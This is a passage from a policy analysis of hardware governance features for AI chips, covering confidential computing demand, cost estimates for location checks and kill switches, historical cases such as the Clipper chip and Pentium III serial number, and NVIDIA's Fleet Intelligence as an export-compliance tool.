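The 18% in production is the more useful number, but it probably still overstates use among companies in general. Half of the sample came from finance, healthcare and government, where an average of 29% had the technology in production, compared with 8% elsewhere. Some answers may also be unreliable. About 12% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with confidential computing, but after IDC defined it, only 6% of all respondents said they had no active plans for it. At least half of the unfamiliar group must therefore have reported a plan, a pilot or a working system.

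The survey is also a poor guide to the market for AI accelerators. It covered organizations with between 500 and 10,000 employees, which leaves out the giant cloud companies that buy many of the chips. IDC asked about confidential computing in general, most of which could run on ordinary processors. None of the white paper's seven findings concerns what buyers would pay.

The survey's results on barriers are more informative. When asked about the main challenges, 84.5% of respondents chose validating attestation chains of trust, which means confirming that a report traces back to a trustworthy manufacturer and approved software. About 75% mentioned a lack of skilled staff, 68% mentioned inconsistent approaches among cloud providers that could lock them in, and 62% mentioned a lack of standards. Only 21% mentioned lost speed, perhaps partly because few respondents had reached production and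 many had never used the protection on an accelerator.

So the step that a regulator would rely on most is also the one customers find hardest. Government spending could therefore also reduce costs for customers. If a government paid for open standards and independent verifiers, even customers with no interest in export controls might find attestation easier to use.

Regulation also seems to account for part of the demand. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to protect data while using it, as well as when storing or sending it. In IDC's survey, 77% of the 600 respondents said that DORA made them more likely to consider confidential computing, but most of these said only "a little more likely", and only 100 respondents worked in financial services. Still, DORA illustrates how a rule can create a market for a security feature when it requires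 something that also protects the buyer.

### The price of protection in lost speed

Purchases are better evidence than survey answers. Google's cloud rents out H100s with confidential computing available, and Apple, Google and Meta run confidential AI services of their own, so at least some large companies consider it worthwhile. IDC's figures don't measure how extensively organizations use it. They count organizations rather than machines, so a bank that protects one small database counts the same as one that protects everything.

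The hourly rate for a protected machine is also only part of its price. A tenant cares about the cost of each token:

**cost per token = hourly price ÷ tokens produced per hour**

If the operator adds no surcharge but the protection lowers throughput by 15%, as in one of the H100 tests, each token costs about 18% more. An owner of $30,000 accelerators would need about $5,300 of extra hardware per chip to make up the loss. With a 3% loss, as on a well-tuned server with eight Blackwell chips, the extra hardware would cost about $930 per chip.

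Both amounts are far larger than the roughly $50 per chip that the most expensive version of the location network would cost over four years if a million chips shared it. Customers who turn on confidential computing accept this cost to protect their own data, and an occasional signed reply to a regulator would add almost nothing to it. But a rule requiring everyone to leave the protection on would impose the same loss on tenants who run public models on public data and have little to protect.

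### When a lock costs more than it saves

Buyers also have to consider that a feature might be used against them or fail. The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that an accelerator costs $30,000 and has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in each of the four years its owner expects to use it. A lock that halves this risk saves, on average,

**4 × 0.1% × ½ × $30,000 = $60**

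Now suppose that over the same four years there is a 0.2% chance that the lock permanently disables the chip by mistake. The expected loss is

**0.2% × $30,000 = $60**

The mistake cancels the whole gain, even though it would affect only one chip in 500.

The assumed risk of theft is probably too high, which would inflate the lock's estimated value. All the losses of AI equipment that Overhaul has recorded come to less than 0.01% of one year's forecast AI spending. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, the lock would save $6, and a 0.02% chance of wrongful disablement would cancel that saving.

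A temporary mistake could also cancel the saving. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years costs its owner about $20.50 a day, so a $60 saving is worth just under three days of use. If an operating license wrongly stopped every chip for three days once in four years, the owner would be no better off, even before counting lost customers.

Such failures could also happen all at once. With 1,000 accelerators, a 0.2% chance that a faulty license service disables the whole cluster has the same average cost as a separate 0.2% risk for each chip. But a small neocloud that could survive losing two chips might not survive losing all 1,000, worth $30 million. It can insure its chips against theft but may find it harder to insure them against a government's mistake.

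Some designs would deliberately disable a chip for good. In the Institute for Progress proposal, an enclosure that detects tampering would wipe its secrets and make the chip unusable. That would hinder a smuggler, but a false alarm would destroy an honest owner's chip.

Location checks do not have this problem as long as they can't stop a chip. The Chip Security Act neither requires nor forbids kill switches, so a chipmaker could still add one. CAIS Action Fund incorrectly describes the Act as forbidding them.

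The R Street Institute raises a different objection, that a location check could itself make chips less secure. It argues that a new communication path into the secure enclave would expose customers' data and defeat the enclave's purpose, and that attackers could also target the landmark servers. This argument is too strong, because attestation already sends signed reports from the chip to outside verifiers, and a location reply could travel the same way. But the new firmware could introduce a flaw that affects every customer with that chip, including those who never export anything. Even a small chance of that could outweigh a $60 benefit.

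The sum comes out differently for a model owner, whose possible loss is the model. As a second illustration, suppose that the theft of its weights would cost a company $1 billion, that the yearly chance of this is 0.1%, and that confidential computing halves it. The saving is

**0.1% × ½ × $1 billion = $500,000 a year**

If the model runs on 1,000 accelerators, the protection is worth $500 per chip per year. The lock in the first example was worth $15. Making up a 3% loss of speed costs about $230 per chip per year, so the company would accept that loss. At a 15% loss, the cost rises to about $1,320, and the company would do better to wait for faster software or guard the weights another way.

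A wrongly disabled chip also matters less to this company than stolen weights, because it can replace the hardware and the encrypted weights still exist elsewhere, but it can't take back a stolen copy. However, these figures support the features that keep weights secret, and a lock on the chip does little to keep them secret. A tenant that runs a freely available model has no weights to protect, so its decision depends only on how sensitive its data is.

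### What customers would have bought anyway

The table lists these amounts next to the customers' reasons to pay. The figures for servers, lost speed and wrongful disablement come from the illustrations above.

| Part of the cost | Rough size | Would customers pay for it without a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Security base | Already in the price of the chip | Yes, and they do |
| Hardening against the owner | About $30 million for a prototype, then more engineering and up to eight years until wide use | A few developers with very valuable weights, for the parts that also stop spies |
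| Servers and staff for location checks | $1 to $12.50 per chip per year for the servers, if a million chips share them; staff extra | Hardly |
| Lost speed | $930 to $5,300 per chip for a loss of 3% to 15% | Yes, if their weights or data are worth more than that |
| Risk of wrongful disablement | $60 per chip at a 0.2% chance | No, they would want compensation |

Supporters of the co-benefit argument are right that shared features lower the regulator's costs. Location checks are cheap largely because customers have already paid for chips that can sign a report. Encrypted links between accelerators could also save money. O'Gara and colleagues describe how these links could protect weights and training data from theft and let a regulator verify or limit how many chips work together. Customers have their own reason to buy these links, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already have them.

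The objection is that customers would have bought these features anyway. A bank that pays for attestation to protect its records does not pay more when a regulator finds a second use for the reports. The regulator saves money by building on what the bank bought, but calling a location check or a license a security feature brings in no new money. Customer demand would add funding only if some customer wanted a feature that the regulator needs and the market doesn't yet supply. The best candidate is tamper-resistant packaging for leading developers.

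Customers are therefore least likely to pay for hardened licensing, where their money would help most. Such licensing is expensive and slow to develop, and ordinary buyers have good reasons to avoid it. The location network is cheap enough that a government could pay for it without help from buyers.

Buyers could want location checks as a way to get access to chips. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks might keep the United States from extending export controls to more countries. A cloud company in Malaysia that could buy accelerators only if they had a location check would surely pay $12.50 a year for each accelerator, and probably much more. Chipmakers would gain too, because they could sell to more countries. This demand comes from the export rules rather than from a wish for security, and it would disappear if the rules did.

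Chipmakers might also benefit from the features their customers would dislike. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies could use them to enforce their terms of service. Some buyers have connected large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips to train AI models, which breaches its terms and may be cheaper than buying data-center chips. A chip that reported or blocked such use could help NVIDIA keep the two markets separate and charge more for data-center chips. The extra income could help pay for engineering the features, but it would come from buyers who had lost a cheaper option.

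## Historical cases: earlier security features that also served someone else

Cost estimates leave out how buyers react when a security feature also gives someone else power over their equipment. Buyers have faced such features in an encryption chip for telephones, a serial number in a processor and a security module in personal computers. A location tag for cloud servers differs from these because its designers meant it for the customers.

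### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary program to improve privacy, with stronger encryption than many commercial products offered. It also disclosed that agencies with legal authority for a wiretap could decode the calls.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how the government could do this:

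1. For each call, the two phones agreed on a new session key, which encrypted the conversation.
2. Each chip also had a permanent secret key, the unit key. The chip used it to encrypt a copy of the session key, added its own serial number and encrypted the package again with a key that all Clipper chips shared.
3. The chip sent this package, the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), along with the call.
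4. Investigators who tapped the line opened the outer layer and read the serial number. They took it, with a court order, to offices in the Commerce and Treasury departments, which each held half of the unit key.
5. The two halves gave them the unit key, which unlocked the session key and both sides of the conversation.

Clipper's session key had 80 bits, compared with 56 in DES, the usual commercial standard. An eavesdropper without the government's keys had 2<sup>24</sup>, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys to try. Whether this made buyers safer depended on what they would have used otherwise. The National Research Council noted that most calls at the time had no encryption, so Clipper would have improved on them. Encryption without a stored key would have been safer still, because there would have been no stored copy to misuse.

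In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that officials worried criminals would use it and persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper. AT&T recalled the original version, and the government agreed to buy a large number of the new one. FBI director William Sessions had sent the White House a briefing on the plan, *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), two months before Clipper was announced. He expected the government to buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, and wrote that the method had to be flawless and also "create a strong perception that it is faultless".

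In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid LEAF, but it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not fully check the contents. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random LEAFs until one passed, then send that one. The call would be fully encrypted, but investigators would find no usable key. The search took about 28 minutes, which was too long for setting up a phone call.

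That June, the government's standards institute, NIST, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, correctly pointing out that the flaw did not weaken users' privacy. The chip could still protect the customer even when it failed to give the government the access it was designed to provide. NIST added that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would more likely buy a different device or encrypt the call a second time. In defending the engineering this way, NIST conceded that a voluntary scheme would miss many of the criminals it was supposed to catch.

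By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 devices in the TSD-3600 line, including models without Clipper. Government agencies were the main buyers of the Clipper-only model. If the government bought all 9,000 devices in the FBI's plan, it accounted for 60–90% of sales across the line. AT&T did not hide the chip, but its product literature did not feature it, so buyers had to know enough to ask about it. According to Blaze's notes to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

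The government also tried an incentive for manufacturers. In 1995 it proposed letting companies export software with 64-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones if an approved agent held a copy of the keys, an arrangement known as key escrow. CNAS's plan to promise chip firms foreign markets in return for governance features is similar. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed its export rules for ordinary strong encryption.

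Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. By then, software could encrypt calls and files at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip, and a database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for spies. So the weak sales don't measure how much buyers disliked government access by itself.

The key escrow that companies bought for their own use is better evidence. Banks had long used systems that could recover old encrypted files, and by 1996 several firms sold software that let an employer unlock its employees' files. These products also kept a spare key, but the customer controlled it, whereas Clipper's users never had access to theirs. CNAS contrasts Clipper's back door with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that protects the phone's owner. The important difference was control rather than secrecy, since the White House had announced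 Clipper's back door on the first day.

### The Pentium III serial number

Intel launched the Pentium III in February 1999 with a processor serial number, a 96-bit number on each chip that any program could read. No government had asked for this feature. In a note for software developers, Intel (1999) suggested using the number to check the identity of members, control access to files and keep track of a company's computers. Intel told the public that the number would make online shopping more secure.

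The Pentium III's serial number was poor evidence of identity. The chip supplied it without a signature, so dishonest software could substitute another number. An H100, by contrast, signs its reports with a secret key. Intel even warned developers not to assume that the Pentium III's number was unique. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared the system to a shop that has to accept whatever ID number a customer recites, without seeing the card.

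Schneier thought the one good use was tracing stolen processors, which Intel had ruled out. In the *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written that February for Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), Brian Gladman also thought the number could help considerably against chip theft, and he saw no sign that Intel was pursuing this. Intel had thus passed over the benefit most like the one now used to argue for location checks.

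Websites and software companies stood to gain the most power. They already used cookies to recognize returning visitors, but one site could not use another's cookies to identify them. A permanent number would let companies combine their records of the same computer. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) quotes a civil liberties lawyer who compared it to a Social Security number. Intel promised not to keep a record of the numbers, but its promise did not bind other companies.

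Within days of the announcement, privacy groups called for a boycott, using a parody of Intel's logo that read "Big Brother Inside". Tech Monitor reported that two other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission and asked it to halt shipments.

Much of the dispute was about how users could turn the number off. Intel had planned to leave it on by default, and it came back on at every restart. After the protests, Intel offered a program that turned the number off by default. The boycott's organizers called this sleight of hand because PC makers, not Intel, decided how to set up their machines, according to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999).

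Gladman also found that other software could read the number after the computer started but before Windows ran Intel's program. A setting in the computer's firmware gave better protection, but Intel recommended that manufacturers leave the number enabled there. A German magazine then reported that software could switch the number back on, and Intel officials acknowledged to developers that a skilled hacker might manage it, according to Computerworld. In March Intel also admitted that some laptop versions of the older Pentium II had left the factory with a serial number enabled by mistake, Oldfield (1999) reported in *Network*.

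Gladman objected that Intel had weighed the benefits and risks of serial numbers on behalf of its customers, when the decision belonged to the owner of each computer. He did not object to serial numbers in principle.

Foreign governments were also suspicious of the number. *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, reported that China's information industry ministry had ordered manufacturers to disable it. Even with the number disabled, government computers with a Pentium III had to stay off the internet. An Intel spokesman told Tech Monitor that, as far as he knew, Intel could still sell the chips to the Chinese government with the number disabled. But the ministry evidently did not consider a foreign company's method of disabling it sufficient, and Cao linked the episode to calls for a Chinese operating system. In Europe, a committee that advised the European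 Parliament on technology wanted a detailed study of the number, the Dutch magazine Computable reported. In 2025, Chinese officials questioned NVIDIA about its chips.

Intel dropped the ID number in 2000. An unnamed Intel source told McCullagh (2000), in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, that the number's benefits were not enough to overcome the "bad rep". The next processor would also lack hardware support for digital certificates, which banks would have liked, so customers who wanted better security lost a potentially more useful feature.

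Intel officially denied that privacy groups had influenced the decision. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) quotes an Intel spokesman who said that security developers had not taken up the number, while Microsoft knew of no software company that had used it. Low adoption and pressure from privacy groups could both explain the decision, since few customers had reason to defend the number and even a moderate backlash could make it more trouble than it was worth.

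### Trusted computing and the owner override

Intel's spokesman said newer technologies would do the job better, including those from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which Intel, Microsoft, IBM and other companies had founded in 1999. The Trusted Computing Group took over the alliance's work in 2003. Its best-known product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores secret keys and a record of how the computer started.

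As the computer starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it, and the module adds that hash to its record:

**new record = hash(old record, new measurement)**

The final value depends on every program and on the order in which they ran. A malicious program that starts late can't restore the value the record would have had without it.

The module can protect a disk by releasing the disk's encryption key only if this record has the expected value, so a thief who removes the disk or changes the start-up software can't read the files. This doesn't require telling anyone outside the machine what the owner is running. The module can also sign the record and send it to somebody else, which is called attestation, and the recipient can then decide whether they approve of what the owner is running.

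The companies promoted trusted computing as protection against viruses and data theft, but they were open about other uses. When Microsoft revealed a more ambitious version called Palladium in 2002, Bill Gates told *Newsweek* that the company had started out thinking about music.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a widely read FAQ that year criticizing the design. He argued that it prevented owners from tampering with software on their own computers so that other companies could rely on that software. A record company could sell songs that buyers could not copy. A software company could create documents that only its own program could open, which would make it expensive for a business to switch to a competitor. Governments might use the same controls to censor documents. Anderson wrote that owners could turn trusted computing off, but they would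 then lose the keys to their protected files, and other services might stop working.

David Safford of IBM replied in October 2002 that critics were confusing the module with copy-protection software that might use it. The module recorded which programs ran but did not block any, and IBM's version was not built to withstand an owner who attacked the hardware. This made it a poor tool for copy protection. Safford's reply did not fully answer Anderson, who worried about what companies would build once enough computers had the module.

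Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a compromise in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He saw security benefits in most of the design but objected to how attestation treated the owner. An attestation report can show that the software has changed, but not whether the owner or an intruder changed it.

Under Schoen's *owner override*, a computer's owner could tell the module to sign a report describing software of the owner's choice. If a bank's website accepted only one company's browser, an owner who preferred another could have the module report the approved one. A virus could not do this, because the override would require someone to be physically present at the computer. The owner would still find out about an intruder's changes, but a company could no longer use the report to control the owner.

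Supporters of trusted computing replied that an override would make the reports worthless to outsiders. They were right, because the owner could then send the bank a false report. Record companies would lose, and so would a business that sends a confidential file to a supplier or a player who wants opponents not to cheat. They all need a report that the other computer's owner can't falsify.

The objection is even stronger for rented AI chips. Schoen was thinking of people who own the computers they use, but tenants rely on attestation to protect them from the chip's owner. An override would let that owner falsify reports without an attack like TEE.fail. It would return control to companies that run their own models on their own chips, but remove the guarantee that tenants pay for.

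The Trusted Computing Group did not adopt the override. Microsoft shelved most of Palladium but used the module for BitLocker, the disk encryption it introduced with Windows Vista. In 2007 the US Defense Department began requiring modules in its new computers, and Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021.

Still, Germany's federal information security agency warned in 2013 that using Windows 8 with a newer version of the module could mean losing control of the operating system and hardware. It was particularly concerned about government offices and critical infrastructure.

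The module's wide use is only weak evidence that buyers wanted it, because Microsoft required it in computers whose owners may never have heard of it. Many of them benefit from it through disk encryption and secure sign-in, neither of which requires reports to outsiders. Attestation is common inside companies, where the employer owns the computers and reads the reports.

The widespread document lock-in that Anderson feared did not happen, but outsiders do now use such features to restrict owners. Some multiplayer games won't run on a Windows 11 computer unless its security module is on, and banking apps may not work on Android phones whose owners have replaced the operating system. Owners can still turn off the module or replace the operating system, but they may lose the game or the app if they do, much as Anderson predicted.

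### NIST's location tags for the cloud

NIST applied the same kind of module to a problem that cloud customers themselves faced. Cloud software moves work between servers automatically, so a job could end up in a country where the customer's data cannot legally go. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2015) describes a prototype that NIST built with Intel and other companies to prevent this.

The prototype first used the TPM to check that a server had started with approved software. The management system then allowed sensitive work only on servers that passed. Finally, it compared the server's location tag with the customer's policy, using a hash of the tag stored in the TPM. If the policy allowed only servers in the United States, the system would not move the work to a server with a foreign tag or no tag. The customer could also use the results as evidence for an auditor.

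The tag held whatever location an administrator assigned when setting up the server, so a server later shipped abroad could keep reporting its old country. That was acceptable for a customer who trusted the operator and wanted to prevent accidents. It would have been useless against an operator who secretly resold chips, because the operator's own staff could assign the tags. A timing check is less precise than a correct tag but much harder to falsify in this way.

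The idea survived in specialist products and official guides. In 2014, while NIST was still working on the prototype, IBM began offering cloud servers with the necessary Intel hardware, and HyTrust sold software that enforced location rules. NIST later included location tags in a 2021 prototype for newer cloud software and a 2022 guide for companies that combine their own servers with a public cloud.

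Location attestation does not seem to have become an ordinary feature of public clouds, where customers usually choose a region from a menu and rely on the provider's contract. Ten years after NIST's report, Rezabek and colleagues were still proposing ways for tenants to verify where their servers were. Customers may have wanted evidence of location, but not enough to manage tags and attestation themselves. Most respondents to IDC's survey named attestation as a challenge, which fits this explanation.

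### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was the second use disclosed? | Could the owner switch it off? | Who held the keys? | What could the owner see as a gain? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Yes, from the first announcement, though AT&T's literature did not feature it | Not in the Clipper-only model | Two government agencies; users had no access | Private calls, but only to someone with a compatible device | Weak sales; the government gave up on key escrow |
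| Pentium III serial number | Partly; Intel promoted online identification but not tracking | Yes, but unreliably | No secret key; any program could read the number | Very little, since hardly any software used it | Intel dropped it from the next processor |
| Trusted Platform Module | Yes, in public specifications and interviews | Usually, but some software then stops working | The module, which does not reveal its identity key even to the owner | Disk encryption and secure sign-in | Very wide use, partly because Microsoft required it |
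| NIST's location tags | Yes; the customer was the intended user | The customer could choose not to set a location rule | The module in each server; the operator's staff assigned the tags | Control over where its work ran, with evidence for auditors | Specialist products and official guides |

Disclosure was not enough to win buyers over. The government disclosed Clipper's back door from the start, which gave customers a reason to avoid the chip. But incomplete disclosure can also cause harm. Intel's admission about the Pentium II made it harder to believe that the company controlled its own feature.

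An off switch helped owners only if it worked reliably and they could use it without losing something they valued. Other software could get around the Pentium III's switch. The TPM's switch works, but a player who uses it may lose access to a game. An AI company would be in a similar position if turning off a location check meant giving up the right to buy more chips.

The cases also differ in who holds the key and what it lets them do. A TPM's owner can't read its identity key, but TPMs are still widely used. Clipper's users objected that an outsider could use a stored key to read their calls. With Activation Lock, the phone's owner has the password. A location check that signs replies with a key inside the chip is closer to a TPM than to Clipper, because nobody outside needs a copy of the key. An operating license is closer to Clipper, because an outsider's key determines what the owner's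 equipment can do.

These outcomes best fit the explanation that owners accept a feature when it visibly benefits them. The TPM gave owners working disk encryption, while the Pentium III's serial number gave them almost nothing. Clipper offered a real benefit, but customers could get the same protection elsewhere without giving the government a key. The benefit compared with the best alternative seems to have mattered, so a governance feature that adds nothing to existing attestation would have little appeal as security.

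These four cases suggest causes but can't prove them. They are well-known cases, not a representative sample, and features that buyers quietly accepted leave less of a record. With so few cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits them all. Price, timing and the type of buyer also varied. Clipper might have sold better at $50, and a company buying 10,000 accelerators can negotiate terms that someone buying one PC can't.

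Buyers also had different alternatives in each case. People who disliked Clipper could encrypt with software, and those who disliked the serial number could buy a processor from AMD. People who needed Windows had less choice about the TPM. Buyers of advanced AI chips are more like Windows users, since few products can replace NVIDIA's. They might accept a feature they dislike because they need the chips, so high adoption alone would not show that they saw the feature as a benefit.

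## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, 2025 to 2026: from optional service to sales condition

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-center accelerators, in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping chips running. Less than a year later, it said it would require some customers to use the service so that they could show export officials where their chips are. This is the most direct test of the co-benefit argument so far, because the same company offered the feature to customers first and tied it to export rules later.

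### A bill in Washington and a summons in Beijing

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. Lawmakers said the technology already existed, but NVIDIA had not publicly confirmed this, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

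The proposal soon caused NVIDIA trouble in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. NVIDIA had designed this chip for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits, and Washington had agreed to let sales resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American experts that NVIDIA could already locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. A later Reuters report, carried by The Standard, also traced the questioning to the American calls for location verification.

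NVIDIA answered that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile states. He also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can find or erase remotely, because those functions are optional software that the user controls. That distinction allowed for the product NVIDIA announced four months later.

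The H20 dispute is weak evidence of how ordinary buyers react to governance features, because Chinese authorities had other reasons to discourage purchases of the chip, including building up domestic chipmakers. Still, NVIDIA had to respond to concerns about a location feature that no law required and that it had not yet released.

### An optional tool for keeping chips busy

In December 2025 NVIDIA described the new software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. They could use it to get more work out of expensive hardware by tracking power spikes, monitoring how busy their chips were, finding hot spots, confirming that machines had consistent settings and spotting failing parts. NVIDIA did not mention smuggling or export rules, and it repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

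That same week, Reuters' sources said the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, and that NVIDIA had demonstrated this privately. An NVIDIA official explained that the estimate would come from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. This was the use that interested Congress most, but the company's public statement mentioned only health, integrity and inventory. Tom's Hardware noted that NVIDIA had not formally confirmed the location function.

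The early version, called GPU Health, included a security benefit for customers. NVIDIA offered to verify the integrity of chips through attestation, alongside tools for power, temperature and performance. The co-benefit argument relies on this kind of guarantee, although most of what GPU Health offered concerned uptime.

NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out accelerators, had tried it early and given feedback. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its view of the whole fleet and its alerts about failures and early warning signs, but did not mention theft, tampering or location. NVIDIA selected this testimonial, so it is weak evidence of general demand, but it does suggest which benefits NVIDIA expected to attract other customers.

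### How the tool works

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds accelerators, and uses a token to link it to an account. The agent reads each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, along with data about the server's processor, disks and network. It sends this telemetry to a service that NVIDIA runs, and the customer views it on a dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer sets a different period.

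The agent is read-only, so it cannot change a machine's settings or stop a chip. NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows customers to inspect and modify it. They can also save a sample of the agent's output to a local file to see what it would send.

Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent also sends a chip's signed measurements to NVIDIA's attestation service. The pass or fail result appears on the dashboard, and the customer can include it in a report. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a set-up guide, limits this integrity check to Blackwell and newer chips with confidential computing turned off. A tenant that turns confidential computing on to hide its model weights needs a separate attestation process. The Fleet Intelligence check therefore does not run on a machine while confidential computing, the customer's strongest protection,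 is on, even though the two use related technology.

The operator can also remove the agent. According to NVIDIA's instructions, a single command deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data. The dashboard would then list the machine as offline. But a server can also go offline for a repair or a network fault, so a regulator would need someone to find out why.

Two later changes made the tool's records more useful to outsiders, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. At first, customers sorted their servers into "compute zones" by data center, state or country, so an operator's staff could assign any location they liked, as with NIST's tags for cloud servers. Since version 1.4.1, the agent has assigned the zones, and customers can no longer create or rename them.

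Version 1.5 then added inventory reports with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature proves that NVIDIA issued the report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent sent truthful data. Export auditors are obvious readers for such a report. Lenders might also want one as proof that the chips exist, since neoclouds often borrow against their chips.

### What the location estimate rests on

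NVIDIA's user guide, set-up guide and release notes do not explain how the agent works out where a server is. Reuters gave the fullest account so far in December 2025, reporting that the software, starting with Blackwell chips, would use the chips' confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The table combines that account with the documentation.

| Chip generation | Does Fleet Intelligence support it? | Does the chip sign proof of its identity? | What the location estimate rests on |
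|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes, with confidential computing off | Presumably network delay, as for Blackwell |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes, with confidential computing off | Network delay, according to Reuters |
| Hopper, including the H100 and H200 | Yes | No | No published method; a delay measurement would locate the server running the agent |
| Ampere and Ada Lovelace | Yes, since version 1.4 | No | As for Hopper |

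A signed identity is useful even without a location, because an operator cannot fake a Blackwell chip. But it does not prove that the chip is inside the server that reports it. If an operator in Malaysia enrolled a server and later moved its accelerators to China, a modified agent in Malaysia could forward the daily challenge to China and return the chip's signature. The identity check would succeed because the signature came from the real chip.

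Timing could expose the detour. If the chip were 2,500 km from the server, the round trip would add at least 25 milliseconds, which is noticeable if the chip signs at a steady speed. But this works only if NVIDIA includes the wait for the chip's signature in its timing. If it times only the exchange with the agent, it measures the distance to the server, which hasn't moved, rather than to the chip. NVIDIA has not said which exchange it times.

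The problem is worse for Hopper, because a modified agent could report the serial number of an H100 that is no longer there. The smuggling network that US prosecutors described in December 2025 dealt in H100s and H200s, so the tool's evidence is weakest for chips that smugglers are known to have moved. The limit comes more from the product than from the chip, since an H100 can sign attestation reports and outside experts have tried timed location checks on it. NVIDIA told Reuters in 2025 that it was examining options for Hopper and Ampere.

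As published, the tool would help an honest operator document where its chips are and might catch a careless smuggler. A determined smuggler who controls the server can get around it in several ways, at least on older chips.

### Three conditions in one month

In early November 2026 NVIDIA began to set conditions for cloud companies, telling its data-center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Days later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. In principle a provider could still refuse to register and go without the status.

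BIS tightened its own rules that month to stop Chinese companies from remotely using restricted chips in data centers in other countries. Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). By November 26, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had reportedly been told to suspend shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*).

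On November 30, NVIDIA announced a broader requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence. It now described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips were where they should be.

No law required NVIDIA to do this, but the company was under heavy pressure. Congress was investigating whether its chips had reached China through Singapore-based Megaspeed, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face lawmakers the next day. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

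The software had changed much less than its stated purpose. It still consisted of an agent, a dashboard and a daily check. In version 1.9, NVIDIA renamed a data field from "integrityCheck" to "verificationCheck". The new name is closer to the language of export control, but NVIDIA said it made the change for clarity and consistency.

### How much of the market the tool covers

NVIDIA said in the November announcement that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center accelerators and that the number was growing. Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million AI chips shipped up to late 2025 gives a rough sense of scale:

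**100,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.5%**

That count includes other companies' chips, and some of the older ones have probably gone out of use. If NVIDIA's working chips made up only half of the total, the share would be 1%. Chips shipped during 2026 would lower the share again. NVIDIA has also said it runs hundreds of thousands of accelerators in its own DGX Cloud. It probably did not count all of those, or it could have announced a larger number.

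Low coverage does not prove that customers dislike the tool. It had been generally available for only about six months, and large cloud companies have their own monitoring systems, so they could reject Fleet Intelligence as unnecessary even if they had no worries about location.

The figure also does not measure how many customers wanted the tool for its own sake. NVIDIA published it several weeks after Southeast Asian providers reportedly began having to register to gain partner status, and others may have enrolled because they expected a similar condition. Because the tool is free, enrollment does not show what customers would pay for it. The figure counts chips rather than companies, and a single very large cluster can hold 100,000 accelerators.

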